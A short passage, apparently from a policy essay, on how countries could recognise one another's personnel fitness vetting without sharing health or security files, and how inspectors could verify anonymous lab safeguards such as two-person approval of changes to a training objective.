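Medical and security files can't easily cross borders, since Europe restricts health data and governments are unwilling to share their reasons for suspecting a spy. Allied countries could accept one another's findings that a person is fit without seeing the files, as American laboratories are already allowed to do for visiting biologists. An agreement with China would have to start with measures that reveal nothing about individuals. Inspectors could confirm that two people approved every change to a training objective, or that nobody worked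 a thirty-hour shift, without learning anyone's name.
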